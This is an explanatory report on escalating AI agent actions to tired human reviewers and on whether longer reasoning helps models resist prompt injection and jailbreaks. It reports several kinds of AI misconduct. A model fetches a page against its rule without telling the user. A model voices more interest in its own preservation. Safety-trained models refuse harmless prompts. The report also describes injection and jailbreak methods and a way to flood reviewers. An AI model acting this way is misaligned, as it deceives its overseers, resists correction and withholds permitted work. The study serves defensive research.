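So far, a human review has had a fixed price. But a reviewer with one free hour can't buy another, so each review also takes time from some other action. The best use of the hour is to start with the actions where a review prevents the most harm per minute:

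p·L·(m of monitor − m of human) / minutes needed.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on AI-written answers. Its score multiplies the probability that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by its impact, then divides by the cost of review. The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by the probability of error alone found about as many wrong answers as ranking by the score. But only about 43 of the wrong answers it found could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 102 for the score. Ranking by probability left 88% of all wrong answers uncorrected, and ranking by the score left 72%.

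Although Park and colleagues' ranking brought an improvement, it left more severity-weighted error, because the severe errors were often hard to correct. They themselves also set how easy each type of error was to correct, so the test doesn't show that anyone can estimate this in practice.

A reviewer of agent actions only has to stop bad actions, not correct them, so a review's value depends on how much better the reviewer can judge an action than the monitor can. The shop's owner knows which branches they meant by "old branches", so asking them about a deletion is valuable. Showing the owner a 300-line script they can't follow adds little, however risky the script is.

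### When reviewing wears out the reviewer

The worked example treated the fresh human and the tired human as separate options, but in practice a system that escalates a lot turns a fresh human into a tired one. Turan models this with the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier, starting from a table of costs in arbitrary units.

| Correct label | Run automatically | Escalate to a human |
|---|---|---|
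| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If the human never makes mistakes, it is better under these penalties to escalate almost everything, because the scoring model could not separate dangerous actions from safe ones well enough and one missed action from the bottom row carries the same penalty as 50 false alarms.

Turan then lets the reviewer tire. After l reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

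r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 80% at the 35th and 60% at the 45th. From the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

A system can fail by escalating too few actions, so that dangerous ones run without review, or by escalating so many that the reviewer approves dangerous ones without proper scrutiny. Turan varied the escalation threshold and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through in either way.

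| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer's capacity is 25, escalating all 125 actions lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. This is because about half of the actions arrive after the reviewer's reliability has fallen to its minimum, when the reviewer misses four out of five dangerous actions.

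This is a simulation, and Turan states that the shape of its results follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it does not show that real reviewers behave this way. The formula also understates the mistakes fresh reviewers make and does not account for rest. The best rates would not carry over to ordinary work, because Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous. An agent whose actions are almost all harmless would need a much lower rate.

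A review can cost much more than its direct cost when it makes an overloaded reviewer less reliable on later actions. Suppose a reviewer is already past capacity and ten actions from the worked example are still to come, each with a risk of $1,000. One more routine review lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points for all ten. That adds $200 of expected loss, 50 times the review's direct cost of $4. An attacker can exploit this by flooding a reviewer with requests.

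### Learning to defer

Turan takes these ideas from research on learning to defer, which studies when a model should decide a case itself and when it should pass it to a person. The field grew out of rejection learning, in which a model declines to answer when it is not confident enough, and each refusal carries a fixed penalty. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces rejection learning to work by C. K. Chow in 1970.

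In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the decision to pass a case to a person should also depend on how good that person is at such cases. They imagine a model that is poor at recognising a type of melanoma without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its doubts. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is a special case of their approach, in which the person's expected error is the same for every input. In their simulations, training models to take the person's weaknesses into account made the combined system more accurate and less biased.

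Alves and colleagues added unequal error costs and limits on how many cases each reviewer can handle. Their method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns cases in batches without exceeding anyone's limit. They tested it on fraud alerts divided among a model and nine simulated analysts. On average, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%, and it did significantly better than an earlier deferral method in five of six scenarios.

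In the remaining scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. Its estimates of which analysts would be right were unreliable, and assigning cases well requires reliable estimates as well as known costs.

DeCCaF limits how many cases each analyst gets, but its analysts don't tire within that limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON, a method that models fatigue. Its simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve. FALCON counts the cases an expert has handled and learns by trial and error when to send another.

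The researchers compared methods by their average accuracy across different ways of dividing work between the model and the expert. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the next best method scored 71.0. On three other datasets, its lead was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. When the methods had trained on the relevant fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 5 points with experts who tired quickly and by 0.8 with experts who stayed alert.

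All the experts in these tests were simulated. In one test, their performance declined along a published curve for radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and FALCON still outperformed the methods it was compared with. But FALCON treats every case as equally tiring and every error as equally bad. The results therefore support the claim that a system should ration a tiring reviewer's attention, but they don't show how to ration it by stakes.

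### Where the rule runs into trouble

Somebody has to choose the value of L used in the rule. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of review from moderators' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a business expects to lose. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis at about $333 by multiplying a typical malpractice payment of $500,000 by the roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a claim. That estimate covers the hospital's cost but omits the harm to patients who never sue. Likewise, an agent's operator who counts only their own losses will check too little whenever an action could hurt somebody else.

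The probability p is even harder to estimate, because serious harm is rare. If an agent has taken 10,000 actions of some kind without harm, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from zero to about three in 10,000. With $1,000,000 at stake, the risk could be anywhere from zero to about $300. In the worked example, the best choice within that range could be the fast check, the monitor or the human.

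Asking the model for its own estimate doesn't solve this. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) simplified the rule by assuming the human is always right. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should then ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. They proved that any consistent bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected loss. They also tested eight models on predicting human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

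DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small model to work through the expected costs before deciding. When the prompt stated how accurate predictions of that kind were, the model made the right choice in all but one borderline case. When the prompt omitted that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Applying the rule was easy once the model had the probability. These were also everyday predictions, which are wrong perhaps a fifth of the time and for which data is plentiful. Data on agents destroying a company's backups is scarce.

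Catastrophic losses cause a different problem, because a large enough L outweighs every other term. Suppose nobody can rule out a one-in-a-billion chance that an action does a trillion dollars of damage. The expected loss is $1,000, so under the worked example's assumptions the action should go to a human. The same reasoning applies to every file read that raises the same doubt, so the system ends up escalating everything and tiring the reviewer.

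When stakes are that high, limiting the possible loss or forbidding the action is often better than more checking. In the worked example, using the fresh human costs $54 in total, $50 of which is the expected loss that remains after the check. If a $5 backup reduced the possible loss from $1,000,000 to $10,000, the backup and the reasoning monitor together would cost about $6. Under the rule, a ban counts as a free check that misses nothing and stops every harmless action, so it costs (1 − p)·B. If doing without the action costs $20, a ban is also cheaper than using the human.

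Finally, the rule prices one action at a time and treats each check's miss rate as fixed. Both assumptions fail when errors are connected. Zellinger and Thomson show that the error rate of a two-model cascade is

(1 − s)·e₁ + s·e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁).

Here s is the share of cases that the first model passes on, and e₁ and e₂ are the two models' overall error rates. D marks the cases passed on, and E₁ and E₂ mark the cases that each model gets wrong. The covariances measure how strongly being passed on is associated with each model's errors. Passing cases on helps most when the first model would have got them wrong, and helps less when they are also difficult for the second model. A monitor that misses 10% of all dangerous actions might miss 40% of the confusing ones that reach it, and the rule has to use the 40% rate.

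Actions are also connected, so harmless-looking steps can add up to a leak even when applying the rule to each step separately shows almost no risk. Blocking a step doesn't always end the danger, because the agent may try again with a different command. If a monitor misses 10% of attempts and its mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. The rule should therefore use a miss rate of 65% for an agent that tries ten times.

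## Does longer reasoning make an agent harder to manipulate?

Having the agent reason for longer is the easiest extra check to add, but it is worthwhile only if it lowers the miss rate. That may depend on whether someone is trying to mislead the agent, so attacks need to be considered separately from honest mistakes.

Attackers manipulate agents in two main ways. A user can type a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model break its safety rules. An outsider can use prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads while working for someone else. Injection is the bigger worry for agents because the agent holds the permissions of a user who has done nothing wrong. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the result they wanted.

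### Clear rules and vague ones

In the January 2025 OpenAI study that started this line of research, Zaremba and colleagues ran two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on the same tasks with different amounts of reasoning. They did not train the models to resist the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. They also varied the attacker's effort, for example by allowing longer prompts or more attempts, to see whether reasoning still helped when the attacker tried harder.

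The simplest tests used arithmetic and mathematics problems. The model was instructed to ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the space with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack more effective, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

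Another test was closer to the work an agent does. The model received a factual question and a web page that contained the answer. The attacker had planted instructions in the page telling the model to output "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. In a more complex version, the model read a series of web results with the planted instructions in the last one. The attack success rate again approached zero once the reasoning passed a certain length.

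These injections were easy to recognise, though. A request to output "COMPROMISED" has nothing to do with a factual question, so the model had no reason to think the user wanted it. The model also had to write only an answer, whereas an agent can delete files.

The results were much weaker where the rules were vague. Zaremba and colleagues tested models on harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The models' resistance to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily with reasoning, even though the score for each question counted only the worst tenth of the model's responses. But when a second model could reword each question up to 25 times and learn from its failures, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned.

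The rewording usually removed the harmful intent, which made the results hard to score. In one example from a related test, the model was asked how people in earlier years had plagiarised academic work without anyone noticing, and it listed familiar methods such as copying without attribution. The automated grader counted the answer as a violation, but Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in it. They attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the grader and the model's own policies, not to a failure of reasoning. If they are right, the test can't show whether reasoning helps with vague rules.

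### Forty human attackers

Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, to break o1-preview's rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The red-teamers faced five levels of reasoning in random order, without knowing which one they were facing. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

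| Measure | Lowest level | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

About one attempt in 11 succeeded at the lowest reasoning level and one in 23 at the highest, so an attacker would need roughly twice as many attempts at the highest level. That would slow down someone typing prompts by hand, but would hardly hinder someone using a program that can send thousands. Success rates at the three middle levels hardly differ, and with only 20 successes at each, the differences are probably noise.

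The drop in the bottom row, from 36% to 19%, looks more orderly, but part of it may come from the prompts rather than the reasoning. The comparison is slightly unfair because every prompt tried at the lowest reasoning level had already worked against a model that reasoned for longer, while every prompt tried at the highest level had worked against one that reasoned less.

### Four conditions

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

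1. The model can divide what it reads into separate parts, so that it can tell data from instructions, and instructions with more authority from those with less.
2. Somebody has written a safety specification, which sets out what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows that specification, either from training or because it is in the prompt.
4. The model can apply the specification to a particular case, including cases unlike any in its training.

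They present their results as evidence about the fourth condition only. They compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. They tested whether models do better with more time to reason, and left the question of how to write good specifications to other research.

In the arithmetic tests, the tags and the instruction to ignore them met the first three conditions. An agent at work often has neither. Suppose the shop's coding agent installs a package and reads its setup guide, which says to run a certain script first. The user wants the agent to follow legitimate setup guides, so a rule to ignore all instructions in files would stop it from doing its job. The agent has to judge whether this instruction serves the user's task, and an attacker will try to write one that appears to.

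### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues ran similar tests in July 2025 for *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, using 12 open models, which anyone can download. They controlled the length of reasoning with budget forcing, in which the experimenter sets a budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the model uses up its budget, the software ends the reasoning and prompts it for the final answer. If the model would stop earlier, the software adds "Wait" to make it continue. The budgets ranged from 100 tokens, or a few sentences, to 16,000.

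In the injection test, each prompt contained a main instruction and a passage of data with an unrelated instruction hidden in it. The prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the data. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In another test, attackers tried to extract a secret phrase from the prompt, and the same model's resistance rose from about 60% to 80% with longer reasoning.

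Longer reasoning made little difference to harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused around 70% of them at every reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are inherently ambiguous, which fits the pattern OpenAI had found six months earlier.

These gains are large, but the starting point exaggerates them. A model that has learned to reason at length may do worse when cut off after 100 tokens than a model that normally answers briefly. A developer who raises an agent's reasoning effort from medium to high is making a much smaller change.

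When Wu and colleagues looked at the reasoning instead of the final answer, the trend reversed. They counted an attack as successful if malicious text appeared anywhere in the reasoning. By this measure, the model R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000, and its resistance to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to steal a password needs to see it only once, so a password in visible reasoning is a leak. An attacker who plants an injection usually wants to change the agent's final action, and Wu and colleagues agree that malicious text in the reasoning is less of a practical concern in that case. Many providers hide their models' reasoning, but this isn't fully reliable. In a competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants extracted hidden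 reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

The exception for injections does not hold when an agent can call tools in the middle of its reasoning, because a malicious call does its damage as soon as the software runs it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could write tool calls into their reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the resistance of one model, Phi-4-reason, fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so this is preliminary evidence. The danger also depends on the system around the agent, since a monitor that checks every call before it runs can still stop a malicious one made mid-reasoning.

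### The argument from probability

Wu and colleagues explain the reversal with a short argument. Suppose that at every step of the reasoning, whatever came before, the next token has at least a small probability p of being malicious. The probability that at least one malicious token appears among the first L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, the probability is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. However small p is, the probability approaches 100% as the reasoning gets longer.

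The argument assumes that p, the risk per token, stays above zero for the whole length of the reasoning. There is good reason to doubt this, because a model that has worked out that an instruction is planted may become less likely to follow it with each further sentence. If the risk per token shrinks quickly enough, the total risk levels off well below certainty. Without the assumption, the argument proves only that a piece of reasoning contains at least as much malicious text as its opening part, which is little help in estimating the size of the danger.

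The argument is also based on what the model writes in its reasoning, not on what it does. A model might write out a planted instruction to explain why it will ignore it. The open models mostly resisted injections better in their final answers as their reasoning got longer, even though that reasoning contained more malicious text.

### Attackers who can tune their attacks

Most of these attacks used ordinary words, but an attacker with access to the model's internal workings can mount stronger ones. Zaremba and colleagues had a program adjust the numbers that represent words inside the model, step by step, until the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. Attackers can't do this through a normal service, but the experiment gives an idea of the worst case. More reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, though an attacker who could adjust enough of these numbers still often succeeded. The model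 had the most trouble when its own task was hard and the attacker's goal was easy, which is a concern for agents doing complicated work.

Images were another weak point. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures slightly altered at the pixel level to make models misidentify them. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that increasing reasoning to the maximum tested lowered the attacks' success rate only from 46% to 39%.

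Their explanation is that a model can only apply a rule to something it can make sense of. If altered pixels have already garbled the model's internal representation of an image, more reasoning still works from that garbled representation. They therefore predict that extra computation will help more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. The name RICH, which stands for "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis", also alludes to the consequence that models which are already robust gain the most.

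To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three related models that can read images: one with no training against altered images, one with a little, and one with a lot. The attacker tried to make the model describe an object wrongly, such as calling a football a "Cube", and could use the model's internal workings to adjust the pixels at each step. As a defence, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt that contradicted the attacker's answer, and repeated it up to five times as a crude way of making the model spend more computation on it.

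The untrained model gave in to a strong attack after an average of 6.2 steps without the sentence and 7.4 with five copies of it. The heavily trained model went from 25.4 steps to 63.2. The lightly trained model gained little against this attack, but against an attacker limited to smaller changes, it went from 18.8 steps to 27.2. These averages cover only 12 combinations of image and question.

McDonald and colleagues also tested real step-by-step reasoning, using the Attack-Bard pictures.

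| Training against altered images | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

They count only the two trained models as having benefited, because they required significance at the 1% level. The untrained model's gain would be significant at the more common 5% level, so that model probably benefited too. The gap between its gain of 6.5 points and the heavily trained model's 11 supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than a yes-or-no result suggests.

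Size did not make up for missing training. On a harder version of the test, a 90-billion-parameter model without such training improved from 27.0% to 27.5%, and a 72-billion-parameter one improved from 13.0% to 18.0%. A newer model built for long reasoning gained significantly from thousands of extra tokens per image only after the researchers had trained its image-processing component. The ICLR 2026 version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* recommends combining defences built in during training with reasoning at the time of use.

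These tests measured image recognition, and a planted instruction in a web page is not much like altered pixels. The model can read the instruction but has difficulty identifying whose it is. Training against attacks can also reduce performance when there is no attack. On unaltered pictures, without reasoning, the model heavily trained against attacks scored 62.0%, compared with 69.5% for the model without that training.

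### Agents in 2026

None of those experiments involved a current agent using real software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report released with the model in July, includes such tests. It compares models with and without thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before an answer or action, on writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing.

The test conditions were generous to the attackers, who refined their injections over many attempts. They had 200 tries at each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios, and ten at each of 129 browsing scenarios. The figures below are attack success rates with no safeguards beyond the model itself.

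| Model | Thinking | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |

For Opus 4.8, thinking cut attackers' success rate by more than half in coding but raised it by about three-quarters in browsing. The browsing result is unlikely to be chance, since attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios with thinking and in 60 without. In computer use, thinking slightly raised the share of attempts that succeeded but lowered the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded from nine to seven.

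Thinking lowered Sonnet 5's attack success rate in computer use from 6.04% to 2.25% but made almost no difference elsewhere. It had no clear effect on Opus 5 in any setting. Opus 5's computer-use results with and without thinking differ by about four successes in 2,800 attempts, and all the successes in each mode came from a single scenario. Anthropic does not explain why thinking helped in some cases and hurt in others.

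Comparing thinking on with thinking off is also coarse, because a developer who matches effort to stakes would more often move between levels of reasoning. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026), a paper mainly about automated ways of finding prompt injections, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra at three effort settings. The results come from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in shopping, everyday tasks and work on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

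| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning effort made the agent slightly harder to manipulate, but only on some tasks. On the GitHub tasks, attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time at low effort, 29.2% at medium and 31.4% at high. The largest improvement was on a second benchmark's tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where the attack success rate fell from 63.1% at low effort to 51.4% at high. Yin and colleagues tuned their attacks against medium effort and did not adjust them for the other settings. An attacker who tuned them against high effort might do better, so the benefit of high effort could be smaller than these figures suggest.

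The last column also shows that repeated attempts were not independent. At 17.6% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The actual figure was 43.6%, because the model resisted some injections nearly every time and followed others repeatedly. For the same reason, letting the agent reason again about the same injected text may not give it an independent chance to notice the attack.

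### Why the results differ

The most consistent pattern in the early studies is that reasoning helped when the prompt contained a rule that settled the matter, and did little when the matter called for judgment. The small effect of reasoning on GPT-5.6-Terra also fits this pattern if modern injections are hard to tell apart from the user's own wishes. Attackers who can no longer get a model to break a clear rule have good reason to look for cases the rule doesn't clearly cover.

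But a model can also use extra reasoning to justify breaking a clear rule. The Opus 5 system card describes an internal session in which a near-final version of the model had been instructed not to fetch web pages with shell commands. The model reasoned that the rule couldn't sensibly apply to one page, and fetched that page without telling the user. Nobody had attacked the model, and Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

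Exposure to hostile text is harder to defend as the main explanation. If each extra token of reasoning gave an injection another chance to work, longer reasoning should make models easier to manipulate in almost every setting. It did in the simulated tool calls, but open models' final answers and Opus 4.8's coding results improved. Exposure probably adds some risk that other effects of reasoning often outweigh.

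Reasoning may also make a model better at carrying out the attacker's task. Zaremba and colleagues saw signs of this in their arithmetic tests. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. The attack began to work with a little more reasoning, and the model rejected it only with much more. A weak agent can therefore look safe because it can't do what the attacker asks.

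Thinking may have made Opus 4.8 less resistant to attacks in Anthropic's browsing tests by making it more likely to finish the tasks that attackers gave it. In these tests, a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, so an agent that obeys an injection but fails to carry it out would count as having resisted it. However, Anthropic does not report how often agents tried and failed, and this explanation would also have to account for the opposite result in coding. Reporting how often agents obey injections separately from how often they complete them would help settle the question.

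The choice of model mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. With thinking on, attackers' success rate in browsing was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic also ran a separate set of injections against several companies' models with reasoning on. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. Yin and colleagues found similar gaps within the GPT-5.6 family, where the same attacker succeeded in 69.6% of attempts against Luna, 18.3% against Terra and 2.9% against Sol. The attacker had never trained against Sol, which makes Sol look somewhat stronger than it is.

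Training is the most likely cause of these gaps, but the evidence is indirect because the companies do not publish enough about how they trained each model. General ability may account for part of the difference between Luna and Sol. It doesn't explain why 29.7% of browsing attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 with thinking on, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5, since Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

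McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis only partly fits these results. It correctly suggests that training comes first. But it also predicts that robust models gain most from reasoning, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 gained little or nothing in most of Anthropic's tests. They may have had little room to improve, since many of the attack success rates against them were already below 1%.

### Reasoning at the right moment

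A small improvement can still be worth paying for when the stakes are high. Suppose that, for some task, the chance of an agent meeting an injection multiplied by the loss if the injection succeeds is $10, and that high effort costs five cents more than low effort. For GPT-5.6-Terra, moving from low to high effort lowers the injection success rate by 1.8 percentage points, which would reduce the expected loss by 18 cents, more than three times the extra cost.

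On the browsing figures for Opus 4.8, switching on thinking would instead add $1.37 of expected loss, or $13.70 at ten times the stakes. A policy of using more thinking when more is at stake would then add the most expected loss on the highest-stakes tasks. So a developer has to test the particular model on the particular kind of work, and repeat the test when either changes. Adding safeguards outside the model is less risky. With Anthropic's strongest set in place, the browsing rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.08% whether thinking was on or off.

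These experiments also leave open a problem of timing. They all used one reasoning setting for a whole answer or task, whereas routing by stakes would raise it for a single action. An injection enters when the agent reads something, and most routing schemes treat reading as low-stakes. By the time the shop's agent proposes to delete a database, it may already have accepted a planted instruction as part of its job. Longer reasoning at that point might uncover the mistake or only produce a better justification for the deletion.

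If reasoning helps mainly by letting the agent spot planted instructions as it reads, developers would have to use long reasoning on every page and file, and routing would save little. Even then, an attacker could try to cut the reasoning short or waste it. Developers could compromise by raising the reasoning effort once the agent has read anything from an untrusted source, and keeping it raised for the consequential actions that follow. ClawSentry already does something similar with its own checks.

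## Does longer reasoning improve judgment when nobody is attacking?

In most sessions nobody is trying to mislead the agent, and any harm comes from its own choices. Avoiding that harm takes good judgment, which means noticing that an action would do harm, working out what the user meant, recognising when only the user can settle the matter, and stopping when the action shouldn't go ahead. With the shop's shared branches, an agent with good judgment would notice the danger to colleagues, see that the request is ambiguous, ask the owner, and leave the server alone until the owner replies.

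Some of this is now written policy. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. An agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible ones.

This kind of judgment differs from accuracy on problems with a known answer. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so more reasoning gives a model more chances to find the answer and check it. But however long an agent reasons, it may be unable to work out what the owner meant by "old branches" if that isn't recorded anywhere it can look.

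A model can also become more accurate while its judgment gets worse. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes up facts slightly more often, and that in a surprising number of cases it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. An agent like that may be worse at knowing when to ask. In the UtilityBench test described earlier, switching on reasoning made one model more accurate but less likely to decline questions it should have declined. High scores in mathematics or coding are therefore weak evidence of good judgment.

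### Harm in scattered pieces

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice harm that nobody points out. A model split each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, into two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the whole request. In the simplest version, one fragment might describe an action and the other its target. In the hardest, the model being tested first had to infer a connecting idea that no fragment named.

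The fragments appeared either alone or scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of book text. Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. For comparison, the researchers also inserted each harmful request whole.

Fu and colleagues present this as an attack, in which somebody hides the pieces on purpose. But agents face a similar task in ordinary work, where the pieces are scattered without anyone intending it. A configuration file may show that the test shop and the live shop share a database, and an old message may show that the backups are switched off, while the user's request includes neither fact. One difference is that the user in the experiment wants the harmful result, whereas a real user would usually be horrified by it.

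Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was at least 95% when the request appeared whole. It fell to 55% when the models had to combine fragments of the request, and to 42% when those fragments were scattered through 64,000 tokens. Failure to combine the fragments doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, correctly reconstructed harmless requests from fragments 95% to 100% of the time.

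Fu and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of a larger model, GPT-oss-120b. The table gives its share of safe responses.

| Reasoning effort | Fragments alone | Fragments in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

With the fragments alone, nearly all the benefit came from moving from low to medium effort. Fu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing a request and recognising it as harmful may compete for a limited amount of reasoning. If so, medium effort is enough for both when there are only a few sentences to read, but finding the fragments in a long text takes more reasoning, so high effort still helps.

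The written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b is consistent with this. With 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, the model wrote an average of 311 characters of reasoning at low effort and failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases. At high effort it wrote 3,884 characters and failed to recognise the harm in 13.0%. The share of cases in which it warned about the harm but complied anyway fell from 20.3% to 10.0%. That fall understates how much better the model became at stopping once it had noticed the harm, because at high effort it noticed the harm far more often and so had more chances to comply anyway.

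Under the earlier cost rule, if the chance of harm multiplied by the loss is $10, moving GPT-oss-120b from medium to high effort saves about 10 cents when the fragments stand alone and $2.30 when they are buried in a long text. The right amount of reasoning therefore depends on both the stakes and how much material the agent has to connect. A deletion at the end of a long session may warrant more reasoning than the same deletion at the start.

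These figures probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are. An automated judge graded each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which meant the response fulfilled the harmful request, counted as unsafe. A vague or incomplete answer therefore counted as safe even if the model had tried to comply.

The effort comparison also covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether high effort leads a model to refuse harmless ones too. In another of the study's tests, two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model gave more safe responses to the fragments than the original, but they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original. Getting an agent to stop more often when it should may also increase its unnecessary stops.

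### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one test, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had, which was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80%.

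The written reasoning suggests that models made these errors because they tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and got the question wrong.

Distraction was one of five types of failure, and it mainly affected Claude models. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted distractions better, but could mistake a trivial question for a hard one if it was worded like a famous paradox. When predicting grades, some models abandoned a sensible first assumption for a plausible but misleading clue, though a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Models also lost focus in logic puzzles with many linked clues. The failure most directly about judgment was that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer.

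Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length in two ways. In the first, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning, much as a developer does by changing the effort setting. In the second, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning. The second method can't show that length caused an error, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong.

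The most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% with five distractions, appeared only with the second method. The decline in logic puzzles came mainly from that method. Claude Opus 4's decline in the counting tests appeared with both methods, so it is better evidence that raising the effort setting can do harm.

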